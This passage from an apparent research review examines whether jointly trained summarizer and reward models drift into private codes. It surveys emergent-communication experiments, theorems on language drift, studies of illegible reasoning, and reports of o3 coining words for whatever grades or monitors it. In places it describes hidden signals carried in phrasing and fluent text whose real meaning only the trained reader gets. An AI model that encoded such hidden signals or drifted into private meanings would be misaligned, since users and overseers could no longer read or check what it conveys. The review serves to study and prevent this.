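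The KL penalty in PLUS only slightly discourages a private code. Suppose the original summarizer would have called a cat lover a dog lover 1% of the time. Always doing so adds 4.6 to the divergence, which adds 0.0046 to the loss at the weight of 0.001 used for Pets. Ordinary English and the swapped code are otherwise equally good, so the loss is slightly lower when both models use ordinary English. But if only the summarizer or only the reward model switched back, the loss would rise by about 3.

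Joint training may also fail to produce a useful code. Skyrms explains that with two equally likely states, almost every starting point leads to one of the two perfect codes, but that this is not guaranteed when one state is much more common or when there are more than two states. The receiver may then always choose the act that suits the common state and ignore the signal, so the sender has no reason to send anything informative. In a profile system, the reward model would fit the majority and ignore the profile.

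### What a frozen reader changes

Freezing the reader fixes $q$. If $q$ is 0.9, training steadily pushes the summarizer towards ordinary usage until $p$ reaches 1, and the two models can no longer drift into a reversed code together. *POPI*, for example, first trains its summarizer against a frozen reader. But if the frozen reader misuses a word, with $q$ at 0.3 for instance, the summarizer learns to misuse it too.

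Even if the reader understands English perfectly, training doesn't determine the meaning of every word the summarizer uses. Bortolotti and colleagues find shortcuts even when the second part of their model is fixed and correct. For example, if the second part correctly decides whether a sum is odd or even, the first part can report every odd digit as 1 and every even digit as 0, and the answer is always right. They also mention driving systems that confuse pedestrians with red lights, since the car has to stop for both.

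Similarly, a frozen reward model might favour short answers both for users who are "in a hurry" and for users who "dislike detail". If no training question separates the two, the summarizer can write either phrase for either user. The result would be a false profile but not a private code, because a stranger would interpret it the same way as the reward model.

A frozen reader may also respond to details that no person would notice. If its scores shift when a profile opens with "This user" instead of "The user", the summarizer can learn to exploit the difference.

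### Extra signals in the phrasing

Ordinary word meanings do not rule out leakage. Divide the profile into its stated content $M$ and its phrasing $W$, meaning the choice among different ways of putting the same content. The information then divides as well:

$$I(Y; M, W \mid x) = I(Y; M \mid x) + I(Y; W \mid x, M).$$

The last term is never negative. If the phrasing carries any information about the user's choice that the content doesn't, the lowest loss the reader can reach goes down.

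In Dana's true profile, the opening words indicate whether the user is under thirty. Suppose half the people with the same stated preferences are under thirty, and the two age groups always choose differently on certain questions. Predictions based only on the stated content have a loss of at least 0.69 on those questions. The opening words can reduce that loss to zero, and so can a plain statement of the user's age.

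The KL penalty could even favour hiding the user's age over stating it, because it penalizes a choice between two common phrases less than it penalizes unusual wording. If the original summarizer used each of two openings half the time, always choosing the one that matches the user's age adds 0.69 to the divergence. If it mentioned a user's age in only one summary in 200, always mentioning it adds 5.3. At a weight of 0.01, the penalty is 0.007 for the hidden signal and 0.053 for the explicit mention.

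Training will not necessarily produce such a signal. The summarizer's openings would first have to vary slightly with age, by chance or through some tendency from pretraining, and the reward model would have to detect that variation. But the two-player formula does not hinder this, since neither opening has an ordinary meaning that concerns age.

### Three theorems on language drift

In October 2026, Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved three theorems about a related case. A single model receives a question $x$, writes out its reasoning $z$ and then gives an answer $y$. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, whatever the reasoning looks like. They define language drift as

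$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(z,y \mid x) \,\big\|\, \pi(z,y \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $P_{\text{human}}$ is the unknown distribution of what people would write. The measure covers the reasoning and the answer together.

The proofs assume a finite vocabulary and texts of limited length. The human distribution, the training data and all the models must give every possible text a nonzero probability, except that the data for outcome rewards need only cover questions and answers, since they contain no reasoning. For each question, some answers must also be more likely than others. A training run under outcome rewards is any sequence of models whose average reward never falls. In supervised training, the model learns to imitate written examples of reasoning and answers, and a run is any sequence of models whose average loss on those examples never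 rises.

Outcome rewards put no upper limit on drift (Theorem 1). The proof uses a model that always gives the best answer but first writes the reasoning a human would be least likely to write. Mixing more of this model into the original never lowers the reward. As its share grows, the probability of every other piece of reasoning shrinks towards zero, so the divergence grows without limit.

Supervised training does have a finite limit (Theorem 2). A model that gave almost no probability to its training texts would have a very high loss, and the loss is not allowed to rise. The limit depends on the data and the starting model and need not be small.

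According to Theorem 3, for any cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher maximum reward. The ideal model always gives the best answer, but people sometimes give others. Drift by this definition is infinite if a model never gives an answer that people might give, so a model under any finite cap must fall short of the ideal. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers cannot both maximize reward and prevent language drift.

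Changes in the answers alone can satisfy the third theorem, so that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Suppose people get a question right 90% of the time, and a model reasons exactly as they do but makes fewer mistakes in the final answer. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, its drift is 0.14. If it is wrong once in 10,000 times, its drift is 0.60, and if once in a million, 1.06. Drift keeps rising as errors become rarer, even though the reasoning is unchanged.

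Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers can account for all the drift, but argue that this is still language drift. On a problem too hard for people, human-like reasoning would usually be wrong, so a model that followed it with right answers must be interpreting the reasoning in some new way. That is a fair description of a private code, but it doesn't cover the easier case, where the human reasoning was sound and the model is merely more reliable.

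### From one model's reasoning to a profile

The first theorem needs a change before it applies to profiles. A reasoning model still sees the question when it answers, so it can write the same nonsense every time without lowering its reward. A reward model never sees the user's history, so if every profile were the same nonsense, it could not tell users apart and the reward would fall. The proof still works if each kind of user gets a different odd text and the reward model has learned to decode them. This pair can get as high a reward as the best pair that uses English, so a reward for prediction alone doesn't limit drift here either.

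The KL penalty in PLUS limits how far the summarizer can move from the original model. If the reward model starts at a loss of 0.69 and training never worsens the combined total of reward and penalty, the reward can improve by at most 0.69. The divergence therefore cannot exceed 69 at a penalty weight of 0.01, or 690 at a weight of 0.001. Over a fifty-word summary, a divergence of 690 allows words that each had a one-in-a-million chance under the original model, so the penalty hardly restricts the text at that weight.

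Text with infinite drift in Sullivan and Koller's sense can still be readable. A summarizer that always wrote exactly "The user prefers cats" for cat lovers would have infinite drift, because people would sometimes phrase it differently. A measure that covers only the text also misses any change in how the reward model uses it, so a measure for both models has to include the reward model's response.

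The second theorem also applies to a summarizer that learns only from human-written profiles, but it limits only the text, not how the reader uses it. The third also applies, but gives little cause for alarm. Suppose people who read a cat lover's history would wrongly write "prefers dogs" one time in ten. A summarizer that makes this mistake less often drifts from them by the same amounts as in the example above, but its profiles become more accurate and remain in plain English. The theorem therefore does not show that good predictions require a code, and on P-2 a reward model given the true preference as an English sentence did as well as PLUS.

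Sullivan and Koller say that outcome rewards allow drift but do not cause it. They cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who argue that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. Sullivan and Koller hypothesize that drift arises when there is no good solution near the starting model, so it must discover new behaviour. They tested this on three small models. Even untrained summaries worked well on Pets, so a solution in plain English was already close to the starting model, whereas untrained summaries barely helped on P-2 and joint training had to find new behaviour.

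## The codes that agents invent when they start without language

Much of the concern about private codes comes from experiments with agents that begin with no language. These agents are small neural networks with random initial weights. Researchers give them meaningless symbols and reward them for success in a signalling game, so any meaning the symbols acquire comes from the joint training. The agents often learn to play almost perfectly, using codes that people struggle to read.

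### Two agents in dialogue

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) describes a game with 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles such as dotted or solid. Only the answerer sees the object, and the questioner has to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. In each of two rounds, both agents send one symbol. The questioner then names the two values, and both agents get a reward of 1 if the answer is right and −10 if it is wrong.

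Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. Random guessing would get both values right about 6% of the time.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers round one | Both values right, training objects | Both values right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 100% | 74.4% |

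With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions. It sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object, such as 14 and then 31 for a filled red triangle. The questioner looked up the pair in a codebook it had learned, which had no entries for new objects.

The second setting has one question symbol for each attribute and one answer symbol for each of the twelve values, but the agents didn't match each symbol to a single attribute or value. The questioner conveyed its whole task in the first round, and the answerer spread its reply over both rounds, so that the second symbol meant nothing without the first.

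In the third setting, the answerer's reply can depend only on the object and the question it has just received, and four symbols can distinguish only four values. The questioner therefore has to ask about one attribute at a time. The agents developed a compositional code, in which the meaning of a message follows from its parts and their arrangement. For example, one symbol always meant "What colour?", and the reply "1" to that question always meant blue.

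This setting changed the vocabulary and the memory together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The test was also small, with about 78 questions from about 13 new objects and six possible tasks.

### Success on noise, and very long messages

Agents can succeed at a communication game without representing the things a person would assume they are communicating about. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated an earlier game in which a sender and a receiver look at two photographs of different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender knows which photograph is the target and sends one of 100 symbols, and the receiver then picks a photograph. In a harder version, the receiver sees different photographs of the same two kinds of thing, so a symbol should help only if it stands for beavers in general.

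Bouchacourt and Baroni then tested the trained agents on pairs of images of pure random noise. Agents from the original game picked the right image 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agents from the harder game scored 87%, more than the 83% they scored on the photographs they had trained for.

The agents' internal representations also suggest that they were not using concepts. Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how closely two networks match in which images they represent as similar. In the original game, sender and receiver scored 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the image-recognition network that supplied their input. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in that network and −0.27 in the sender. For a cabin in a field and a telephone, the similarity was 0.02 in the image-recognition network and 0.94 in the sender. The input already contained information about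 kinds of object, and joint training moved the agents' representations away from it.

For more than 99% of pairs of noise images, the sender's preferred symbol changed when the target switched from one image to the other. A symbol apparently meant something like "the image with more of some property". *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) describes this as unsurprising, since agents can easily win such games by encoding low-level detail, perhaps even pixels, in an arbitrary code.

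Invented codes can also be much longer than necessary. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) had a speaker identify one of 1,000 inputs to a listener in at most 30 symbols. Some inputs were far more common than others. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, pairs that succeeded more than 99% of the time used an average of 29.4 symbols. The best possible code would average 2.3, and the 1,000 most common English words average 3.7 letters. With an alphabet of 1,000, one symbol and an end mark would have been enough for any input, but the agents still used almost 30.

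The speaker faced no penalty for long messages, and even an untrained listener found them easier to tell apart. When Chaabouni and colleagues penalized the speaker for length, the average message length fell to 7.2 and the speaker used shorter messages for common inputs, just as common words are shorter in human languages.

### Measuring whether a code is compositional

Researchers need a way to score codes that they cannot read. The usual measure is topographic similarity, or topsim, which checks whether similar meanings get similar messages. For every pair of objects, it takes the distance between their meanings, $d_{\text{meaning}}$, and the distance between their messages, $d_{\text{message}}$, and computes the rank correlation between the two:

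$$\text{topsim} = \rho\big(d_{\text{meaning}},\, d_{\text{message}}\big).$$

A score of 1 means that the two distances rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Here are three invented codes for four objects:

| Object | Ordinary code | Swapped code | Jumbled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | red circle | blue square | red circle |
| Red square | red square | blue circle | blue square |
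| Blue circle | blue circle | red square | blue circle |
| Blue square | blue square | red circle | red square |

Counting the attributes and the words that differ gives the distances:

| Pair of objects | Attributes that differ | Words that differ: ordinary | Swapped | Jumbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
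| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Topsim** | | **1** | **1** | **−0.5** |

The jumbled code names two of the four objects correctly but scores −0.5, while the swapped code names none correctly and scores 1. Topsim measures how regular a code is, so an English speaker could misread every message in a code with a perfect score. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) points out that a compositional code with synonyms or free word order can score badly, so a low score doesn't prove that a code is disordered either.

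### New cases don't require a compositional code

Kottur's agents did best on new objects when their code was compositional, which might suggest that success on new cases indicates a compositional code. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) tested this on a much larger scale in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*. The receiver had to reconstruct the sender's whole input. In the setting they examined most closely, an input had two attributes with 100 possible values each, giving 10,000 combinations. A message had three symbols from a vocabulary of 100, giving a million possible messages. A tenth of the combinations appeared only in the test.

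Many pairs of agents got more than 98% of the new combinations right, and the topsim of their codes ranged from 0.11 to 0.64. Chaabouni and colleagues also used two stricter measures of compositionality. Of the 141 settings they tried, only four showed a significant correlation between accuracy on new combinations and any of the three measures.

One code was almost completely entangled, yet the receiver interpreted new combinations of attributes with over 99% accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the symbols in any one position across messages, the receiver got both attributes right at most 8% of the time. No position carried one attribute by itself, so an observer could not have worked out the code one symbol at a time.

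Variety in the training data mattered far more. With only ten values per attribute, the agents got none of the new combinations right. In another test, each value appeared in fewer combinations while the number of examples stayed the same, and accuracy fell from 92.7% to 22.8%. A large channel did no harm, contrary to what Kottur and colleagues had suggested. For the larger input spaces, the smallest channel that worked had, on average, about six times as many possible messages as inputs.

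Other work also finds only a loose link between compositionality and generalization. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, found that non-compositional languages can do as well as compositional ones on new cases, or better, depending on the task. *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022) argues that compositionality is important, but also describes earlier runs in which codes with low compositionality scores handled unseen data well.

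High accuracy on new cases is good evidence that two models have learned something general, but not that their code is compositional, let alone that a person could read it. This also applies to PLUS, because its main results measure accuracy on new contexts.

New receivers do learn compositional codes faster. When Chaabouni and colleagues froze trained senders and paired them with new receivers, the correlation between topsim and learning speed was 0.87 for receivers with the original design and 0.35 for a different kind of network. But these receivers learned from thousands of examples, whereas a user who opens a profile has only that profile.

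### Language models with invented words

Since 2024, researchers have put pretrained language models into similar games. The models adapt by reading a record of earlier rounds in their prompts, while their weights stay fixed. The experiments therefore show which conventions such models can pick up, but not what further training would do to them.

Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024), in *Searching for Structure*, gave pairs of Llama 3 models random nonsense words, such as "watopo", for combinations of shape, colour and amount. About 70% of exchanges succeeded in the first round and 75% later, against 25% by chance. The words became more regular with use. In one run, "pepi" came to mark two shapes and "pitite" three. In that run, "sunupepi" described both a blue pair and an orange pair, so the word did not convey colour. On average, only 62% of the final words were unique.

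In *Shaping Shared Languages*, pairs of people played the same game, and 84% of their words were unique. Pairs of one person and one model succeeded less often than human pairs, but their words were shorter and more varied than those of model pairs, and closer to those of human pairs. The model adapted to the person because the person was a player, whereas PLUS has no human player during training.

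Knowing English does not ensure that a model will invent a compositional code. In *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.4 mini communicated about eight objects using 25 possible messages, and each kept a private notebook. Over three runs, they reached a final accuracy of 86.7%, compared with 25% by chance, but topsim averaged only 0.10. Most agents kept a list of whole messages and their meanings.

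In one run, the sender used a compositional code, and its notebook gave every letter a meaning, such as A for red, C for blue and D for circle. The receiver used a lookup table of whole messages, yet the pair still succeeded 88% of the time. A summarizer and a reward model could differ in the same way, so we may learn little about how the reward model uses a profile by reading it, even if the profile makes sense to us.

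When English is available, models mostly keep using it until something makes it harder to use. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe one of ten images so that another model could pick it out. When limited to a single word, GPT-4o coined new words for 14% of everyday photographs and 64% of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. When allowed two words, it coined almost none. Some of the new words, such as "Surfdog", are easy to understand, but others, such as "Zylo", are not.

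Carmeli and colleagues also told GPT-4o to invent a concise language. Descriptions of about ten characters gave 89% accuracy on images of flags, compared with 79% for ordinary language. A receiver that did not know about the special language did 10 to 15 points worse on flags and 30 to 40 points worse on the computer-generated scenes. This receiver is an outside reader, so the gap directly measures how private the code was.

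*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer task, in which one agent observes the symptoms of a fictional alien and the other looks up the treatment and sends instructions. With a limit of 2,000 characters per round, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 kept to English and succeeded 92% of the time. The researchers then cut the limit to 150 characters and let the agents discuss their conventions between rounds. GPT-5.4 came to write "@L12gA" for a gentle 12-second tone near all six of the alien's faces, starting from the left.

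Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from about 320 to 1,700. Many of these codes were compositional, and agents could often interpret new combinations. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue that most people would struggle to decode them, although perplexity shows only that the text doesn't look like English. Without the discussions, agents generally failed under the tight limit. Two weaker models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, stayed close to English even with the discussions and never succeeded.

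Pressure to be brief therefore made the codes of agents that started without a language more like human language, but it led agents that already knew English to drift away from English.

### What a summarizer and a reward model have in common with these agents

PLUS trains its models much as the early experiments did. The same two models work together throughout, and training rewards success. In both of Chaabouni's experiments, as in PLUS, the reader learns from exact derivatives and the writer by trial and error. The channel is also far larger than it needs to be. On P-2, the dataset with two kinds of simulated user, a summary needs to make only one distinction, and there are countless ways to do that in fifty words of English.

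The P-2 test is also easier for a codebook to pass than Kottur's. Kottur's new objects were combinations that had no entry in the codebook. The new contexts in P-2 come from the same two kinds of user as in training, so a codebook with two entries could pass. The version of Pets with new animals is much closer to Kottur's test, and PLUS did well on it.

Other conditions differ. The summarizer and the reward model start with English, and the prompt and the KL penalty put some pressure on the summarizer to keep using it. The length limit leaves room for full sentences. Bouchacourt and Baroni's sender saw both images and could choose a symbol to suit that pair, but the summarizer never sees the target question, so it can't rely on a code that works only for one comparison.

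These differences make drift into gibberish much less likely than it was for agents that started without a language. Games with invented symbols cannot test whether familiar words would take on new meanings, because the symbols had no ordinary meaning at the start.

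## How pretrained language changes when models are trained for success

To find out whether familiar words take on new meanings, researchers need agents that already use those words. In several experiments, agents first learn English by imitating people and then receive rewards for success at a task. These agents are much closer to a summarizer, which also knows English before it gets its first reward.

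### Agents that bargain in English

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) taught pairs of agents to divide a few books, hats and balls by exchanging messages. Each agent values the items differently and can earn up to 10 points, but both get nothing if they fail to agree. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. This taught the agents to write fluent English, but they gave in too easily, so the researchers trained them further with reinforcement learning, using the agent's points as the reward.

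When Lewis and colleagues updated both agents in a negotiation, the agents' language diverged from human language. They report this in one sentence, without figures or examples, so we don't know how the language changed. To prevent the drift, they kept one agent fixed and gave the other one update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. The trained agent's perplexity on messages written by people then rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and even that rise may reflect different bargaining choices rather than stranger English.

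Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score against the fixed partner from 5.4 to 7.1, but its score against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3, as more negotiations ended without a deal. Agents trained or set up to maximize points tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the fixed partner than on people.

The strongest version of the agent, which also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation, would open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which annoyed the people it was bargaining with. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent treated these openings as phrases that get an offer accepted, because they usually came just before the end of the human dialogues. "Deal" lost its usual meaning even though the agent's English was fine and its training partner was frozen.

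In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured the drift that comes from updating both models. They jointly trained a French-to-English and an English-to-German translator, rewarding them only for the final German. The German gained 8 points on BLEU, a standard score for similarity to a human translation, while the intermediate English fell from 27 to 12.

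### A picture game with human listeners

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested the drifted messages on people. In their game, a speaker sees two cartoon scenes and describes one, and a listener has to pick the scene the speaker meant. The scenes show two children, Mike and Jenny, in situations such as camping, and each has about six captions written by people.

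On pairs of scenes that are hard to tell apart, people who read a random human caption of the target chose the correct scene 81% of the time. They chose correctly 97% of the time when another person had picked the caption while looking at both scenes, so ordinary English was good enough for the task.

The researchers compared several speakers, each with a listener that trained alongside it:

- One speaker learned from rewards alone, using symbols with no prior meaning.
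- A captioning model learned to imitate the human captions and never saw the other scene.
- Fine-tuned speakers began as that captioning model, and the game's rewards then changed their weights, with or without a KL penalty.
- Another speaker practised captioning and the game at the same time.
- Rerankers left the captioning model unchanged. It wrote 20 candidate captions, and the reranker learned which one to send.

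The table gives the percentage of correct choices on the difficult pairs.

| Speaker | Listener trained with it | People |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards alone | 98 | 50 |
| Captioning only | 77 | 78 |
| Fine-tuned, no KL penalty | 82 | 62 |
| Fine-tuned, KL penalty | 79 | 69 |
| Captioning and game together | 94 | 71 |
| Reranker | 92 | 81 |
| Reranker that also models the listener | 83 | 86 |

People did better with plain captions than with messages from any speaker whose captioning weights had been changed by reward training. The clearest case is the speaker trained on both tasks, whose own listener reached 94% while people reached 71%. Giving captioning ten times the weight in that speaker's training did not help people, who scored 69%.

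The result with the KL penalty is the most relevant to PLUS, which relies on the same kind of penalty. The penalty prevented the collapse into nonsense, but people still scored nine points lower than they did with plain captions. The penalty strengths and models differ too much to assume the same drop for profiles. Still, a penalty can keep text looking like English while the text becomes less useful to people.

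### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of message drift. One is structural drift, a loss of grammar or fluency. A speaker fine-tuned without the KL penalty described a scene with "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. They measured this drift by the log probability of a message under a separate language model, where lower values mean less natural English. The average was −8.6 for the captioning model, −442 for the speaker fine-tuned without the penalty, and −11.8 for the speaker fine-tuned with it.

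In semantic drift, a message taken literally no longer fits what it describes. One reranker sent "the tent is in the tree" for a tent on the ground, and Lazaridou and colleagues interpret this as using "tree" to mean the ground. They measured semantic drift by the log probability of the message under a captioning model given the target scene, and also counted the words that the message shared with the human captions.

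These measures catch large errors more easily than a single shifted word. The reranker that picked the caption about the tree averaged −8.8, close to the captioning model's −7.7, while the speaker that repeated "camping" averaged −280. The tree example is also a little ambiguous, because the captioning model might simply have made a mistake. But if the reranker regularly picked captions with that mistake, the listener could learn to use it, and "tree" would take on a new meaning even though the captioning model hadn't changed.

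Pragmatic drift is harder to detect because the message is fluent and true, but the trained listener gets information from it that a person does not. In one test, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both scenes. People could only guess which scene was the target, yet the trained listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had come to use the sentence for something more specific, such as a yellow hat or darker pixels in the target image.

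No score for the text alone would detect this, so they compared the trained listener's success with that of people. To rule out the other kinds of drift, they restricted the speaker to captions that people had written for the target scene. Then they let training change more and more of the two agents:

| What the rewards could change | Trained listener | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of caption | 88% | 92% | −4 |
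| Also the speaker's image network | 92% | 90% | +2 |
| Also the listener's image network | 96% | 88% | +8 |

Every message in this experiment was a human-written sentence about the right picture, yet the trained listener still did better than people. Some of its lead may come from skill at recognizing images, since most of the change in the gap comes from the listener improving rather than people doing worse. Image recognition is a harder way to explain the "Mike has a hat" example, because the sentence gives no reason to choose one scene over the other.

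Freezing the listener did not fully solve the problem. The speaker that practised both tasks was trained with a listener that had learned from human captions and was then frozen. The speaker reached 80% with that listener but only 68% with people.

### The same kinds of drift in a profile

Each kind of drift could affect the profile of Dana, who wants short answers with working code and no opening warning:

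| Drift | What the summarizer writes | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | "User prefers prefers short code code code." | The grammar has broken down. |
| Semantic | "The user wants formal answers." | Dana has no such wish. The summarizer now uses "formal" for answers that skip the warning. |
| Pragmatic | "The user asks practical questions." | This is true of Dana and of most other users, but the reward model takes it to mean that she dislikes warnings. |

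A language model could flag the first profile, and Dana could flag the first two. She would probably approve the third. To discover the problem, somebody would have to compare what the reward model predicts from that sentence with what an outside reader would predict.

Profiles may drift even though tastes are easy to describe in English. In the picture game, people scored 97% with good English captions, but the speakers drifted anyway.

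Other differences suggest that profiles are more likely to keep their ordinary meaning, though this too is inferred from a different system. The captioning model in the picture game had a vocabulary of 2,685 words, and the jointly trained listener learned to interpret messages during the game itself. Both models in PLUS start out knowing far more English, but this should protect the meaning of words such as "short" and "code" better than that of a vague phrase such as "practical questions".

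### Drift on tasks the model cannot already do

The speakers in the picture game were small networks of an older type. Sullivan and Koller, who proved theorems about what outcome rewards permit, also tested when current language models drift in practice. They used three base models, trained to predict text but not to act as assistants: Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with about one billion parameters each, and Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion.

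The task was GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. Some runs used outcome rewards, and the others trained the models to imitate worked solutions. Each combination of model and method had five runs, for a total of 30.

Since nobody can calculate a model's distance from human language directly, Sullivan and Koller measured how well other models could follow its reasoning. They based the test partly on *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026). They cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through, and showed each fragment to three small chat models, which guessed the final answer without seeing the original question. A guess counted as correct if it matched the trained model's own answer, even when that answer was wrong.

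In the table, legibility is the score for outcome rewards minus the score for imitation, summed over the ten cuts. A negative number means that the reasoning learned from outcome rewards was harder to follow than the reasoning learned from imitation.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after outcome rewards | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after imitation | 32% | 24% | 63% |
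| Legibility to outside models | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility to outside models, at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Legibility to the other runs | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Legibility to the other runs, at similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems, but it often gave the right answer and then continued with new questions. About two-thirds of its measured improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems, and only their language drifted. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts as a side effect when reinforcement learning has to discover new behaviour.

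The drift was mild. In a problem about dog grooming, Llama called the $100 grooming price "the total cost of the dog". In another problem, it wrote a subtraction backwards, as "2 - 25 = 23". It got both answers right, and a patient reader can see what it was doing. Sullivan and Koller also checked that the models used their reasoning. Swapping in reasoning from a different problem made the model's original answer less probable.

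Their conclusion about new tasks is plausible, but Qwen is the only example of a model that already knew the task, and it may differ from the other two in other ways. Sullivan and Koller also compare against models trained on human solutions, so the results don't show that rewards made the reasoning less readable than it was before training. Layout could also matter. In their printed examples, Llama often restates the facts before calculating anything, and a fragment of such reasoning reveals less of the answer even if every sentence is clear.

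The content a preference profile needs is usually much easier to express than the solution to a hard problem. On P-2, the summarizer only has to write whether the user puts honesty or helpfulness first. But training can reward such a sentence only after the summarizer writes it. If the untrained summarizer mentions honesty in even one summary in fifty, training can make such mentions more common, much as it taught Qwen to stop. If it never mentions honesty, it may end up using an arbitrary phrase instead.

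Without example summaries from P-2, it is unclear which of these happened there, but the prompt listed the possible attributes, which would have made the plain sentence easy to produce. This reading of PLUS is an inference from arithmetic problems, and neither group of researchers tested it.

### Separate runs, separate habits

The last two rows of the table come from a test in which each run's reasoning was given to the other four runs of the same model trained by the same method. For Llama and Gemma, the runs trained on outcome rewards followed each other's reasoning less well than the runs trained by imitation did. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run had drifted in its own direction, even though all the runs of a model started from the same point and trained on the same problems.

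Some of this difference is expected, because the imitation-trained models had all copied the same human solutions, which would make them alike, while nothing pushed the others towards a common style. Even so, training two models on the same data does not guarantee that they will use words alike.

If summarizers and reward models drift like this, a user could have trouble even if they stay with the same service. Suppose Dana approves a profile, and a year later the company trains a new pair of models on the same kind of data. The phrase "practical questions" may not have the same private meaning for the new reward model as it did for the old one, in which case Dana's saved profile would have a weaker or different effect.

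### Reasoning text in recent large models

Developers often reward large reasoning models mainly for their final answers. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) of OpenAI tracked the vocabulary of the company's o3 model through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Early on, the model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whatever might be grading or monitoring it from outside the scenario.

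The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot these terms. They also quote METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, on GPT-5's similar habit of using "Redwood", the name of a research group, for almost anything related to AI safety or testing. These are capable models that know English very well, so a good command of English does not rule out such changes of meaning.

The evidence on unreadable passages is more disputed. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 paper by Jose, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, which found that leading models sometimes write apparent nonsense in the middle of valid reasoning. Removing the nonsense considerably reduced performance, which suggests that it helped the models. Sullivan and Koller also cite Panfilov and colleagues (2026), who found unreadable text in the internal reasoning of leading models.

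However, part of Jose's evidence came from a faulty setup. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran the experiment on DeepSeek's R1 model through a different hosting company, using 100 difficult science questions with three attempts at each. GPT-4o graded the reasoning, giving higher scores to less readable text. The average score fell from 4.3 in the original data to 2.3, and the share of responses scoring 7 or more fell from 20% to zero. Accuracy rose slightly, from 36.6% to 40.5%.

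Jose found this convincing and conceded that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims, but he still finds it interesting that the models get some use out of unreadable text. The rerun did not repeat the test in which Jose removed passages. That test also has a weakness, because deleting part of a model's reasoning leaves it with text unlike anything it would normally write, which alone could cause mistakes. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes difficulty reproducing unreadable reasoning in open models and problems with using language models to judge it.

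Researchers disagree about whether outcome rewards normally cause drift, as in the discussion of the LessWrong post *The unintelligibility is ours*. Schoen argues that one should expect changes of meaning by default, and that the strings of repeated words in the finished o3, such as "disclaim disclaim", came largely from the later safety training. A critic replies that o3 is an outlier, and that many other capable models reason in much plainer English, including some that probably had more reinforcement learning.

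Developers may have trained those other models to reason readably without announcing it, so the models' plain English does not show what outcome rewards do on their own. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better documented. According to Sullivan and Koller, its developers reported that its output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, and penalizing language switches made the text more readable but reduced performance.

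That trade-off probably matters less for profiles, because a profile only has to report a few tastes, while a reasoning model may need its written reasoning to reach the answer. The change in the meaning of "scoreboard" is a more relevant warning. The word looks normal in any one text, and the researchers recognized its new meaning only by reading a great many. A user normally sees only one profile, so they might not notice a similar change.

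## Ways to tie the text to human language

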